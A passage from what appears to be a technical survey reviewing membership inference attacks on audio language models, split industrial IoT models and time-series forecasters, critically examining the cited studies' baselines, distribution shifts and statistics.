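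In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) attack Audio Flamingo 3 and Music Flamingo. The developers published lists of the training data for both, so the experiment needs no shadow models. Ghosh, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Music Flamingo* that they made the model by retraining Audio Flamingo 3 on its original data plus more speech, and then on music. The speech recordings used to train Audio Flamingo 3 are therefore members for both models.

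The attack scores each recording in two stages, because an auditor may not have the transcript used in training:

1. The model answers the instruction, always choosing the most probable next token (a word or part of a word).
2. The attacker treats this answer as if it were the correct text and records the probabilities the model gives to its tokens.

This measures the model's confidence, which can differ from its accuracy. Suppose the speaker says "biopsy", and the model gives "autopsy" a probability of 0.95 and "biopsy" 0.01. The loss is 4.6 on the true word but only 0.05 on the model's own word. This would be a serious error under Teixeira and colleagues' attack on transcription models, but weak evidence of membership under the two-stage attack.

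Dong and colleagues compute 30 numbers from the token probabilities, including the average loss, the loss on only the least likely or most likely tokens, several versions of entropy, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and the loss divided by the compressed length of the text. Logistic regression combines the 30 numbers into one score. It trains on nine-tenths of a dataset's recordings, whose membership is known, and predicts the membership of the rest, repeating with a different tenth held out until every recording has a score. A real attacker would rarely know the membership of so many recordings, and a classifier trained this way can exploit any difference between the outputs for members and non-members, whatever its cause.

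Members come from each dataset's official training split and non-members from its test split, with 1,000 to 2,500 of each. To measure how much the splits differ before any model is trained, Dong and colleagues built three blind baselines with the same kind of classifier:

- The metadata baseline uses duration, file size, and the number of words and characters.
- The text baseline uses how often words and pairs of words occur.
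- The acoustic baseline uses averages of pitch, loudness and the distribution of energy across frequencies, which reflect the voice, microphone and room.

The table gives the AUC of the attack on each model and of each baseline. The first five datasets contain speech, Clotho and CochlScene contain everyday sounds, and NSynth contains single musical notes.

| Dataset | Attack, Audio Flamingo 3 | Attack, Music Flamingo | Metadata | Text | Acoustic |
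|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 0.938 | 0.709 | 1.000 | 0.611 | 0.998 |
| GigaSpeech | 0.876 | 0.905 | 0.719 | 0.756 | 0.789 |
| TED-LIUM | 0.700 | 0.689 | 0.649 | 0.857 | 0.987 |
| VoxPopuli | 0.620 | 0.681 | 0.551 | 0.603 | 0.667 |
| SPGISpeech | 0.519 | 0.507 | 0.516 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| Clotho | 0.524 | 0.489 | 0.511 | 0.471 | 0.482 |
| CochlScene | 0.573 | 0.604 | 0.523 | 0.653 | 0.593 |
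| NSynth | 0.623 | 0.621 | 0.527 | 0.617 | 0.627 |

The attack on Audio Flamingo 3 scores a high 0.938 on LibriSpeech, but this is not evidence of memorisation, because acoustic features separate members from non-members almost perfectly without the model. The metadata baseline also does surprisingly well, given that both splits contain short and long recordings. A difference in file format could explain this, because file size relative to duration would then reveal which split a recording came from.

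Dong and colleagues also ran the attack on two groups of members, each from a different training dataset. It separated Clotho recordings from SPGISpeech recordings with an AUC of 1.0, which shows how readily the attack's signals respond to differences between datasets.

### What the correlations and the GigaSpeech result can establish

Dong and colleagues also report the correlation between the attack's scores and those of the blind baselines, and treat a high correlation as a sign that the attack detects the distribution shift. On LibriSpeech, the correlation with the acoustic baseline is 0.78 for Audio Flamingo 3 and 0.34 for Music Flamingo.

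These figures are less informative than they seem, because any two scores that both separate members from non-members will correlate. Suppose each score follows a bell curve within each group, the group averages are d₁ standard deviations apart on one score and d₂ on the other, and the scores are unrelated within each group. The overall correlation is then

r = d₁d₂ / √((4 + d₁²)(4 + d₂²)).

With the AUCs on LibriSpeech, this gives 0.66 for Audio Flamingo 3 and 0.33 for Music Flamingo. Most of the first correlation and nearly all of the second could therefore arise even if the attack detected real memorisation. Calculating the correlations separately for members and non-members would be a better test.

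GigaSpeech is the only dataset on which the attack clearly beats all three baselines for both models. This could be a sign of memorisation, but *GigaSpeech* (Chen, Chai and colleagues, 2021) describes two differences between the dataset's splits that could also produce this result. Audiobooks make up 26% of the 2,500-hour training subset used for Audio Flamingo 3, and none of the test set. That subset also includes only clips for which automatic checks found no disagreement between audio and transcript, whereas professional transcribers prepared the test set. The training clips are therefore probably easier for any speech recogniser, and simple averages of pitch and loudness would not fully capture how easy a clip is.

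Even when an attack beats a blind baseline, its success can therefore come from a distribution shift. Running the same attack on an audio language model that was not trained on GigaSpeech would show how much of the 0.876 comes from the choice of clips.

### Results on matched data

SPGISpeech and Clotho are more useful for measuring memorisation because all three blind baselines are close to chance. Both datasets have carefully constructed splits. SPGISpeech contains short clips from company earnings calls. In *SPGISpeech* (2021), O'Neill, Lavrukhin and colleagues assigned the clips at random but kept all clips from one call in the same split. *Clotho* (2019) describes generating 2,000 possible splits and using the words in the captions to choose one with similar content on both sides.

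On these two datasets, the attack's AUC is between 0.489 and 0.524. With 1,000 to 2,500 recordings in each group, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.01, so the results are at or barely above chance. Dong and colleagues conclude that both models protect individual training examples well.

That conclusion is plausible for this attack. SPGISpeech has almost two million training clips, and only one pass over them trained Audio Flamingo 3's language model. Two earlier passes trained the adaptor and encoder but kept the language model's parameters fixed. A model trained this way probably memorises little about any one clip.

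But the attack never uses the true transcript, and an attacker who has it might find more. The paper also reports only AUC, which could hide a few strongly memorised recordings. The blind baselines have a similar limit. Das and colleagues point out that two sets that look alike on average may still differ in their unusual examples, so a study that reported TPR at low FPR would need to check for such differences.

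### Whether models memorise a voice and its words together

Dong and colleagues next tested whether the models had memorised the words, the sound, or the combination. They repeated the attack after replacing the recording with silence, random noise, or a synthetic version. For speech, a text-to-speech model read the same words in one of a few standard voices from LibriSpeech. For Clotho, another model generated a new soundscape from the caption. They did not resynthesise NSynth because its labels contain too little information to recreate a note.

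| Dataset and model | Original | Silence | Noise | Resynthesised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxPopuli, Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.620 | 0.521 | 0.539 | 0.484 |
| VoxPopuli, Music Flamingo | 0.681 | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.498 |
| SPGISpeech, Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.519 | 0.494 | 0.503 | 0.498 |
| SPGISpeech, Music Flamingo | 0.507 | 0.503 | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Clotho, Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.524 | 0.512 | 0.492 | 0.479 |
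| Clotho, Music Flamingo | 0.489 | 0.492 | 0.517 | 0.500 |
| NSynth, Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.623 | 0.500 | 0.488 | – |
| NSynth, Music Flamingo | 0.621 | 0.481 | 0.490 | – |

Whenever Dong and colleagues replace the original audio, the AUC falls to about 0.5. They conclude that the models memorise a voice together with the words it spoke, but neither alone. On this view, the main privacy risk is that a model could link a person to a statement.

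The results do not establish this. The two matched datasets, SPGISpeech and Clotho, had almost no membership signal to lose, so the conclusion rests on VoxPopuli for speech and on NSynth, which has no voices. On both, the acoustic baseline outperforms the attack on Audio Flamingo 3 (0.667 to 0.620 on VoxPopuli and 0.627 to 0.623 on NSynth). Resynthesis makes voices and recording conditions similar across recordings, so it would remove the signal whether it came from a distribution shift or from memorization.

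VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament, has a shift of this kind. Wang, Rivière and colleagues (2021) ranked speakers by how long they spoke, then assigned those who spoke least to the test set and those who spoke most to the training set. Some politicians who rarely speak English there may have stronger accents, which could make any model less confident when transcribing them. The attack could detect that difference even if the model had memorised nothing.

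The split also places each speaker in only one group, so the attack could be detecting familiar voices instead of particular recordings. Resynthesis would remove that speaker-level signal too.

However, the attack on Music Flamingo probably doesn't rely on the same acoustic features as the baseline. Its AUC on VoxPopuli is 0.681, slightly higher than the acoustic baseline's. The correlations between the attack and that baseline are only 0.07 and 0.08, about what the formula above predicts for scores that are unrelated within each group. The attack could still respond to an accent or speaking style that those features describe poorly.

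The silence test also can't detect memorised transcripts if the attacker scores the model's own answer, as in the two-stage method. Silence removes the words as well as the voice, so equal lengths of silence would produce identical answers for members and non-members, and the AUC would be close to 0.5. To test memory for text, the attacker would have to supply the original transcript and measure the model's loss on it. The paper doesn't make clear whether Dong and colleagues did this.

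A better experiment would split each speaker's recordings at random before training. Researchers could then use voice cloning to create four versions of the test:

| | Original words | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| **Original voice** | both match training | only the voice matches |
| **Different voice** | only the words match | neither matches |

If the model had memorised the pairing of voice and words, members' advantage in the first cell would be larger than the separate effects of the voice and the words could explain. Testing cloned speech in the original voice would also show whether the attack fails simply because synthetic speech is clear and easy to transcribe.

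Dong and colleagues suggest that developers could protect people by disguising voices before training. Their experiment changed the recordings only when testing models that were already trained, so it doesn't measure this protection. A direct test would train a model on disguised voices and attack it with the original recordings.

### AudioTrace

Sun and colleagues study the case where an attacker, such as a podcaster, has a recording but does not know what questions, answers or captions the developer paired with it. They count a recording as a member if it appeared in any training triple.

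To avoid a distribution shift, Sun and colleagues collected 1,285 recordings from YouTube videos published in 2026 and randomly divided them into 640 members and 645 non-members. The recordings are mostly news and conversation and last up to five minutes. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a transcript, a caption and 5 to 10 questions with answers for each member. The researchers then fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Omni, SALMONN-2 and Step-Audio-2-mini), training each for three passes over the members. They started from versions trained on data from before 2026.

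The controls are much better than in most earlier audio experiments. Blind classifiers based on pitch and duration, on the words, or on acoustic features were right 51% to 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. Sun and colleagues also ran simple attacks on two of the models before fine-tuning and got AUCs between 0.484 and 0.499, so the members' questions and answers were not noticeably easier from the start.

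The first attacks were adapted from ones designed for text and video. One group measures the model's confidence at the positions where it reads the audio, although no correct word exists there. Another cuts the recording into two-second pieces, reverses their order and measures how the model's uncertainty changes. A third plays part of the recording and asks the model which of four later clips comes next, because a model may remember the order of events in its training data. None had an AUC above 0.523. With this many recordings, an attack that guessed at random would usually score between 0.47 and 0.53.

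Their own attack, AudioTrace, relies on proxy questions, which are substitutes for the unknown questions used in training. It works as follows:

1. The attacker asks the target model 30 times to write a question about the recording. They add a request for a transcript and one for a caption, making 32 queries.
2. The model answers each query while listening to the recording.
3. The attacker gives each answer an uncertainty score. One version averages the negative log-probabilities of the 60% of tokens the model found least likely.
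4. They average the K highest scores, with K normally set to 2, and predict "member" if the result is low.

If s₁, …, s₃₂ are the scores in descending order, the last step computes

S = (s₁ + … + s_K) / K.

Using only the most uncertain answers helps because most questions may be easy for any recording. Suppose 30 answers have an average uncertainty score of 0.05 for both a member and a non-member. The remaining two score 0.9 and 0.7 for the member, and 1.4 and 1.0 for the non-member. Averaging all 32 gives about 0.10 for the member and 0.12 for the non-member, while averaging the top two gives 0.8 and 1.2. Rejecting easy patches served a similar purpose in the attacks on segmentation models. In practice, the choice of K changed the AUC by only about 0.01 to 0.02.

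The target model generates the proxy questions because fine-tuning may have taught it to produce questions like those in its training data. Sun and colleagues compared this approach with a fixed list of 30 general questions, such as "What is the main topic discussed?", and with an attacker who knows the real questions and answers. The table gives the best AUC for each.

| Target model | Adapted text and video attacks | Fixed questions | AudioTrace | Known questions and answers |
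|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.512 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.815 |
| SALMONN-2 | 0.518 | 0.546 | 0.592 | 0.823 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 0.523 | 0.525 | 0.596 | not reported |

AudioTrace works better than the alternatives available to a podcaster, but its best AUC, about 0.60, is too low to support an accusation. At an FPR of 5%, a version that combines several uncertainty scores detected 5.7% to 10.4% of members. If 10% of the recordings an auditor checked were members, fewer than one in five accusations would be correct, even at the 10.4% detection rate.

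An attacker with the training questions and answers found over 40% of members at the same FPR, so the model clearly retains more than AudioTrace can find. Results on matched data therefore depend heavily on what the attacker asks and which text they score. This is another reason to treat the near-chance AUCs on SPGISpeech and Clotho as results for one attack. However, a model fine-tuned three times on 640 recordings should also memorise much more of each one.

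The quality of the proxy questions explains part of the gap. When Sun and colleagues kept only the three proxy questions closest to the real ones, the combined score's AUC rose from 0.552 to 0.621 for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 0.590 to 0.682 for SALMONN-2. A real attacker could not make this selection. Questions written by a different model, Qwen3-Omni, were less similar to the training questions and gave lower AUCs of 0.538 and 0.556.

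More training on the same recordings also increased leakage. For SALMONN-2, five passes instead of one raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.63. Increasing the number of trainable parameters raised it from 0.56 to 0.67 and also made the model better at transcribing and answering questions about recordings it had not trained on.

Hiding token probabilities would offer limited protection. One version of the attack uses only the model's text output. The model answers each question eight times, and similar answers suggest membership. This version had an AUC of up to 0.544 against Qwen2.5-Omni.

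The experiments also provide better evidence than VoxPopuli that the membership signal depends on the audio, because their members and non-members come from a random split. Strong noise greatly weakened the attack even when the attacker knew the training questions and answers. Compressing the audio with a neural codec and reconstructing it left the AUC almost unchanged, so the signal does not require an exact copy of the waveform. But noise obscures both the words and the voice, and the codec preserves both, so neither test shows whether the model memorised who was speaking.

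### Testing a collection instead of a recording

When one recording gives too weak a signal, a musician or broadcaster can test many together. This is called dataset inference. Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, apply it to models that generate audio or music from a description. The auditor needs a set of suspected members and an equally large set of recordings that the model certainly did not train on. They compute several membership signals for every recording and combine them into one score. Welch's t-test then compares the two sets' averages:

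t = (average suspect score − average non-member score) / √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n),

where n is the number of recordings in each set and s₁² and s₂² are the variances of their scores. The auditor concludes that the model trained on the suspect set if a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The table compares the best attack on single samples with the number of suspect samples the collection test needed. FIGARO generates musical notation, and the other three generate sound.

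| Model | Training data | Best single-sample AUC | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | about 4,000 hours | 0.553 | 900 |
| FIGARO | 176,000 music files | 0.517 | 300 |
| AudioLDM2 | 29,500 hours | 0.548 | 300 |
| TANGO | 46,000 clips | 0.705 | 20 |

These numbers are roughly what the formula predicts. If the two sets' average scores are d standard deviations apart, the test needs about 11/d² recordings in each set. An AUC of 0.705 corresponds to d = 0.76 and about 19 recordings, while an AUC of 0.548 corresponds to d = 0.17 and about 380. Combining several signals can reduce the number of recordings needed, as it seems to have done for FIGARO.

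By the same rough calculation, a podcaster could use AudioTrace's scores to test about 100 episodes together against SALMONN-2 or Step-Audio-2-mini, and over 300 against Qwen2.5-Omni, though Sun and colleagues did not try this.

Proboszcz and colleagues acknowledge that most artists do not have enough recordings for three of the four models. Clips in AudioCaps, a dataset used to train all three sound generators, last ten seconds, so 900 of them total two and a half hours. An artist could cut an album into clips to reach that number, but clips from one album are not independent. If every pair of scores had a correlation of only 0.01, 900 clips would provide about as much evidence as 90 independent ones.

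Suitable non-members are even harder to find. An artist might compare released songs with unreleased ones, but the unreleased songs may be newer and recorded with different equipment. With 900 recordings in each set, a shift of 0.11 standard deviations in the average score is enough to pass the test, even if the model trained on neither set. Proboszcz and colleagues state that the two sets must come from the same distribution, and they used official training and test splits in their own experiments. Their main results include no blind baseline.

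## Industrial IoT models split between a device and a server

Collaborative inference, also called split inference, divides one neural network between a small device and a more powerful server. It suits the industrial Internet of Things (IoT), the networked sensors and controllers in factories, because these devices seldom have the computing power to run a large network. The attacks on segmentation and speech models all begin by submitting the image or recording in question to the target model. An attacker who controls only the server cannot do this, because the server runs only half of the model.

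Suppose a factory wants to detect worn bearings in a pump. Sending every raw vibration reading to a remote computer takes time and bandwidth and raises privacy concerns, as *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) notes of cloud processing in general. The device on the pump therefore runs the first few layers of the network, which might turn 2,000 readings into 64 numbers, and sends only those. The server runs the remaining layers and returns the probability that the bearing is worn. If d is the device's part and s the server's part, the whole model is

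f(x) = s(d(x)).

*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) says this design gives a certain level of privacy because the server receives d(x) rather than x. That privacy applies to the reading the pump has just taken, but membership inference targets the older readings used to train f. If the server's operator trained the model, it already has those readings and needs no attack. The attack matters when, for example, a pump manufacturer trained the model on its customers' breakdowns and rents the server from another company.

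### What the server can and cannot do

Researchers usually assume that the server follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. It knows the parameters of s and sees each vector d(x) that a device sends. It cannot read the parameters of d or choose inputs for d. *Ensembler* (2024) calls a server "query-free" if it cannot query the device's part. The paper lists two attacks open to servers, among others: membership inference and model inversion, which reconstructs the current input from d(x). Researchers abbreviate both to MIA.

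Suppose the device reduces a reading x to the single number d(x) = 2x, and the server computes the probability of a fault as s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The server's operator has an old record with x = 1.5 and the label "fault", and wants to know whether it is a member. The model's confidence in that label is s(3), about 0.95, for a loss of about 0.05. But the operator does not know that the device doubles its input. If the device multiplied by −2 instead, the confidence would be s(−3), about 0.05, and the loss about 3. The operator can evaluate s at any number but cannot tell which number the device would produce for this record, and so cannot use either a loss threshold or LiRA.

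Device traffic alone is not enough for membership inference. Working devices mostly send new readings, and even when a vector produces a very confident output, the server receives it without the record it came from.

### Replacing the missing half

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Membership Inference Attack Against Collaborative Inference in Industrial IoT*, devised the first membership inference attack on collaborative inference. They argue that earlier attacks assumed the attacker could either query the whole model through the system's programming interface or had its parameters, and that neither assumption is realistic in a factory. Their method, "transfer-inherit shadow learning", relaxes both.

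The paper's abstract does not define what the shadow model transfers or inherits. It reports high effectiveness on "different datasets and various settings" but names no datasets and gives no figures. This supports the claim that such an attack is possible, but does not show how much a factory's model leaks.

Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Membership inference attacks against split inference via knowledge transfer*, criticise the earlier query-free approach for submitting the record under test directly to the shadow model, which may be poorly aligned with the target. Shokri and colleagues' attack classifier examined the target's own output, but here the attacker has only the shadow's output. If the target memorised the vibrations of one unusual breakdown and the shadow never trained on them, the shadow's output contains no evidence of that memorisation.

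Their attack, KTMIA, makes use of the half that the server does have. The attacker joins a "pseudo-client" d̂, a stand-in for the device's part, to the real server part, and trains the combination

f̂(x) = s(d̂(x))

so that it inherits the original model's memory of its training data. The attacker can then submit any record to f̂. The abstract does not specify the training objective. A simple version would keep s fixed and adjust d̂ until f̂ gives correct answers on the attacker's own labelled records.

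In the pump example, keeping s helps because it determines the sign of w in a stand-in d̂(x) = wx. If faults in the attacker's records have positive x, training must make w positive, because s returns a high probability of a fault only for positive numbers. An independent shadow doesn't have this constraint. Its device part could multiply by −2 and its server part could compute 1/(1 + eᶻ). This shadow would give exactly the same answers as the target, but every number passed between its halves would have the opposite sign. Joining its device part to the real s would reverse every prediction.

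The server could also use the vectors it receives to improve the stand-in. If readings usually lie between −3 and 3 and the device sends numbers between −6 and 6, the magnitude of w is probably about 2. Attacks that reconstruct inputs already do something similar. *LightSplit* (2026) describes one called SDAR, which uses adversarial networks to train a substitute device part so that its intermediate values resemble the real ones. Gao and Zhang's *PCAT* had earlier used a pseudo-client to steal a split model's function and its client's data.

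Yi and colleagues report superior performance on several benchmark datasets in their abstract, even under worst-case query-free conditions, but give no figures there. The attack should work only to the extent that s, the server part of the model, has memorised the training records. If the device runs most of the layers, s may have memorised little. A stand-in can also memorise the records used to train it, a problem that also raised doubts about Li and colleagues' distillation attack on language-model recommenders. To test how much of the signal comes from s, researchers could rerun the attack with an identical stand-in joined to the server part of a model that never trained on the candidate records.

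### When the network is split during training

In split learning, the device and server train the two parts together. The device sends d(x) for a training example, usually with its label. The server finishes the calculation, updates s, and sends back the gradient the device needs to update d. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) distinguishes split learning from split inference, where the server receives only forward activations at prediction time. It also distinguishes a passive server, which analyses the messages, from an active one, which manipulates the gradients or training objective.

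In both *UnSplit* (2021) and *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), the server cannot query the device's part of the model. But a server in split learning repeatedly receives a vector for every training record, so it only has to work out which vector a candidate record would produce. DP-SGD would limit what the finished parameters reveal, wherever the model is split, but it would not hide these vectors.

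In *P3SL*, Fan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) propose a system in which each device chooses its own split point and adds noise to the vectors it sends. Their testbed had four Jetson Nano boards, two Raspberry Pis and a laptop, but for the membership tests they simulated seven clients training VGG16-BN, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The attacker uses a shadow model of the client and an attack classifier, as Shokri and colleagues did.

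The table compares this attack with the reconstruction of input images, before the devices add noise. A higher similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, means the reconstruction looks more like the original.

| Split point | Similarity of reconstructed image | Membership attack, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 77% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.37 | 76% |

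Membership accuracy was also 75% or 76% at the other split points. Moving layers onto the device therefore makes images harder to reconstruct but does not help hide membership. This is expected if the attack uses the model's final output, because f is the same function wherever the model is split. The accuracy of an attack on the intermediate vectors might depend on the split point, and the paper does not make clear which signal its classifier receives.

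Attack accuracy fell to between 48% and 51% when the shadow and target models had trained for different numbers of epochs (passes through the data), such as 50 and 70. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that misalignment weakens the attacker. A drop to chance may instead come from a decision threshold that no longer fits, as with Chobola and colleagues' liver models. A curious server could avoid the mismatch because it takes part in every epoch and so knows how long the target has trained.

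Fan and colleagues also tested L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on large parameters:

training loss = prediction loss + λ · (sum of the squared parameters).

With λ = 0.08, the attack's accuracy fell from 76–77% to 50–51% at all three training stages. The paper concludes that P3SL is robust to membership inference, but the protection comes from a penalty that any model could use, not from the choice of split points or the noise. The paper also does not report the classifier's accuracy with this penalty, so the attack may have failed because the model learned little from its training data.

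P3SL has another exposure that these tests don't cover. Devices upload the parameters of d so that the server can combine them, every five epochs in the experiments. The server can then run d on any record, so it no longer faces the query-free problem. It can compute the target's output itself, or compare d's output with the vectors the device sent. Devices that split the network at point 10 added little noise (σ = 0.02, compared with 2.15 at point 1), so a match might be easy to find. Fan and colleagues did not try this attack.

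### Edge devices that train without a central server

*EdgeLeakage* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) studies "swarm learning", a design with no permanent server. Every device trains a complete model on its own data, and the group picks a different device to combine the models each time. The model is not split, and the attacker is another participant. It has an easier task than the server in collaborative inference because it holds a full copy of the model. It also doesn't need a separate shadow model, because it knows which records its own local model was trained on.

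A trained attack classifier stayed above 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on News, a collection of about 20,000 newsgroup posts, when there were equal numbers of members and non-members. With unbalanced data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 83% with two devices to 40% with five. *EdgeLeakage* attributes the decline partly to combining models, which hides each device's contribution, and partly to the classifier's bias towards the more common answer. Attacks using simpler signals were less accurate, with prediction confidence giving 66% with four devices and entropy giving 57% with three.

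The paper's strongest claim concerns a "differential" attack on CIFAR-100. It compares groups of examples by the distance

F = ‖ average of φ(y) over one group − average of φ(y′) over the other ‖,

where φ converts each example into a set of features. The attack moves a candidate between groups and checks how the distance changes. When four devices held different mixtures of classes, it was right 80% of the time, compared with a stated baseline of 25%.

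That baseline implies a choice among four devices, and it is too low. The paper lists the classes each device held: 28 of the 100 belonged to one device only, 38 to two and 34 to three. Someone who looked up a photograph's class and guessed at random among the devices that held it would be right

0.28 · 1 + 0.38 · ½ + 0.34 · ⅓ ≈ 58%

of the time without using a model. Someone who also knew how each class was divided could do better. Classes cannot explain the accurate results that the paper also reports for devices with similar data. But the pseudocode takes the devices' training sets as an input, and an attacker who had those would not need to infer membership.

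L2 regularisation with a weight of 0.001, far below P3SL's 0.08, did not noticeably weaken the differential attack, though it worked better against conventional attacks.

### Factory systems and benchmark data

Despite the industrial setting, the evidence about split models comes mostly from standard benchmarks.

| Study | Is the model split? | Attacker | Data in the membership tests |
|---|---|---|---|
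| Chen and colleagues (2022) | At inference | Server | Abstract names none |
| Yi and colleagues | At inference | Server | "Several benchmark datasets" |
| Fan and colleagues | During training | Shadow-model attacker | CIFAR-10 photographs |
| *EdgeLeakage* | No | Another device | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, newsgroup posts |

*Machine Learning Model Complexity as a Mitigation Strategy Against Industrial Espionage* (2025), from the research institute SINTEF and the telecoms company Ericsson, uses industrial time series. It runs black-box attacks on predictive maintenance models, which forecast when a machine will need repair, and tests whether models that use several kinds of measurement resist the attacks better than models that use one. But its abstract doesn't describe a split between device and server. P3SL's 76% result comes from photographs, and Fan and colleagues leave time series to future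 work.

The difference could change the result in either direction. CIFAR-10 photographs are mostly unrelated to one another, whereas a pump in normal operation produces thousands of nearly identical vibration traces. A trace recorded a second after a member would have almost the same loss, so an attacker could hardly tell the two apart. Attacks on models of meter and sensor series face the same difficulty. A rare breakdown has no near-identical traces from normal operation, and the model may memorise it more strongly. It is also the record a competitor would most want to find. A factory test should therefore report TPR at low FPR separately for faults. It should also keep all traces from one breakdown in the same group.

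## Forecasting and imputation models trained on meter and sensor readings

A forecasting model takes the recent past of a series, such as a building's electricity use, and predicts the next values. An imputation model fills gaps left by a broken sensor or a lost connection. Both train on readings that can reveal a lot about people. A smart meter shows when someone is at home and which appliances they run, and an EEG records the electrical activity of a patient's brain. These models usually run as a single system, so an attacker who holds a series can submit it directly. The attack is difficult because the output contains no classes and because one long series supplies thousands of nearly identical training examples.

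### Cutting a series into windows

To train a forecaster, developers slide a window along each series. The first L readings in the window (the lookback) are the input, and the next H (the horizon) are the correct answer. If the window moves one reading at a time, a series of T readings gives T − L − H + 1 records. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) used a lookback of 100, a horizon of 20 and series of 15,000 readings, so each person's series gave 14,881 records. Neighbouring records share 119 of their 120 readings, and most readings appear in 120 records.

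An attacker can test the membership of one window or of all the data a person contributed, but a model's errors on neighbouring windows are too strongly correlated to treat each window as separate evidence.

An ordinary forecast comes without a probability, so the attacker measures how far it is from what actually happened. The mean squared error (MSE) and mean absolute error (MAE) depend on the scale of the data, so an error of 10 kilowatts is small for a factory and enormous for a flat. SMAPE avoids this by averaging

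|y − ŷ| / (|y| + |ŷ|)

over the horizon, where y is the true value and ŷ the forecast. It lies between 0 and 1, so Johansson and colleagues can rescale it to log(SMAPE / (1 − SMAPE)), the same form that LiRA uses for a classifier's confidence.

### Trend and seasonality

Two forecasts with the same mean squared error (MSE) can be wrong in different ways. If the true values are 1, 2, 3, 4, then the forecasts 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 1, 2, 5 both have an MSE of 1. The first is always too high, while the second is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and its best-fit straight line matches the true values exactly.

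Koren, Goldsteen and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models*, expected forecasters to reproduce such structure especially well for series they trained on. They turned it into two sets of attack features:

- For the trend, they fit a low-degree polynomial to the true values and another to the forecast. The features are both sets of coefficients and the distance between them.
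- For seasonality, they apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform, which describes the data as a sum of waves across time and across variables. The features are again both sets of coefficients and the distance between them.

The attacker in their experiments already has 450 known members and 450 known non-members per trial, and trains classifiers on these features. The results are therefore closer to an upper bound for an auditor than to what an outsider could achieve. The data were EEGs from 32 patients and ECGs (heart recordings) from 600 people. The table shows the TPR at 1% FPR for a horizon of five readings.

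| Target model | Parameters | EEG, MSE only | EEG, seasonality | ECG, MSE only | ECG, seasonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 800 | 3% | 7% | 1% | 3% |
| TCN | 1,000 | 23% | 42% | 1% | 2% |
| LSTM | 34,000 | 18% | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| NFT | 130,000 | 20% | 37% | 1% | 2% |
| TimesNet | 160,000 | 2% | 6% | 3% | 36% |
| PatchTST | 3 million | 7% | 63% | 34% | 99% |

Across models, the best combination of features raised the AUC by 3% to 26% compared with MSE alone. Five EEG readings span only 20 milliseconds, so the features describe the shape of a very short curve rather than calendar seasons.

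Koren and colleagues put different patients in the member and non-member groups, and on the EEG data each group had only about 14 patients. This seems to have affected the results for the TCN. Attacks on it had an average AUC of 0.82, although a network with 1,000 parameters can hardly have memorised individual windows from about four million time steps. More likely, the training patients' signals were easier to forecast, or the network had adapted to those patients in general. On the ECG data, where each group had about 255 people and such differences should largely average out, the TCN's AUC was 0.56.

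The coefficients of the true series, which do not depend on the target model, are a second possible leak because a classifier could use them to recognise patients. They can explain only a little of the success, since the same coefficients were available in the attack on DLinear, which found at most 7% of members. The 99% against PatchTST on ECGs is the strongest evidence of memorisation in the study, because the model is large and the groups are not small.

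### Several forecast signals in one likelihood ratio

Johansson and colleagues adapted LiRA by replacing the classifier's confidence with forecast signals. They used six: MSE, MAE, rescaled SMAPE, the trend and seasonality distances, and the distance between TS2Vec embeddings, vectors that a separate neural network computes from a series. For each signal s, the attacker records its mean and variance over shadow models that trained on the window (IN) and over those that did not (OUT). The combined score is

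Λ = Πₛ N(s_obs; μ_in,s, σ²_in,s) / N(s_obs; μ_out,s, σ²_out,s).

Multiplying the ratios treats the signals as independent, which means assuming a diagonal covariance matrix. But the signals are correlated, because a forecast with a high MSE nearly always has a high MAE too. If two signals each give a ratio of 3, their product is 9, but if the second is almost a copy of the first, the combined ratio should be only about 3. A full covariance matrix would correct this, but for six signals it has 21 separate entries instead of 6, and Johansson and colleagues could not estimate them reliably from 64 shadow models. Earlier work on language models used more than 400 shadow models.

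Their second attack, Deep Time Series (DTS), uses a neural network to select the signals. The network receives the true values and the forecast side by side, and learns to recognize forecasts for members from the shadow models' known members. To score a whole person, both attacks multiply the scores of all that person's windows.

### Results for one window and for one person

Johansson and colleagues attacked an LSTM, a standard network for sequences, and N-HiTS, a more accurate recent forecaster. In each of five runs, they drew 100 people, trained the target on 20, and used another 20 as non-members. They used a validation group to stop training before the model overfitted. The EEG series are one minute long, and the electricity series (ELD) cover about 20 months.

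The paper describes the ELD meters as Portuguese households but includes only meters averaging at least 200 units an hour. Each hourly value is the sum of four quarter-hourly readings in kilowatts, so the cutoff is an average load of 50 kilowatts, roughly a hundred times that of a typical home. Most of the "individuals" were therefore probably businesses.

In the "online" setting below, the shadow models trained on random halves of the 40 members and non-members. Each cell gives the TPR for single windows at 0.1% FPR, then the TPR for whole persons with no false positives. The RMIA attack compares an example with others from the population.

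| Attack | EEG, N-HiTS | EEG, LSTM | Electricity, N-HiTS | Electricity, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMIA, using MAE | 3.4% / 100% | 2.0% / 41% | 1.2% / 59% | 1.0% / 16% |
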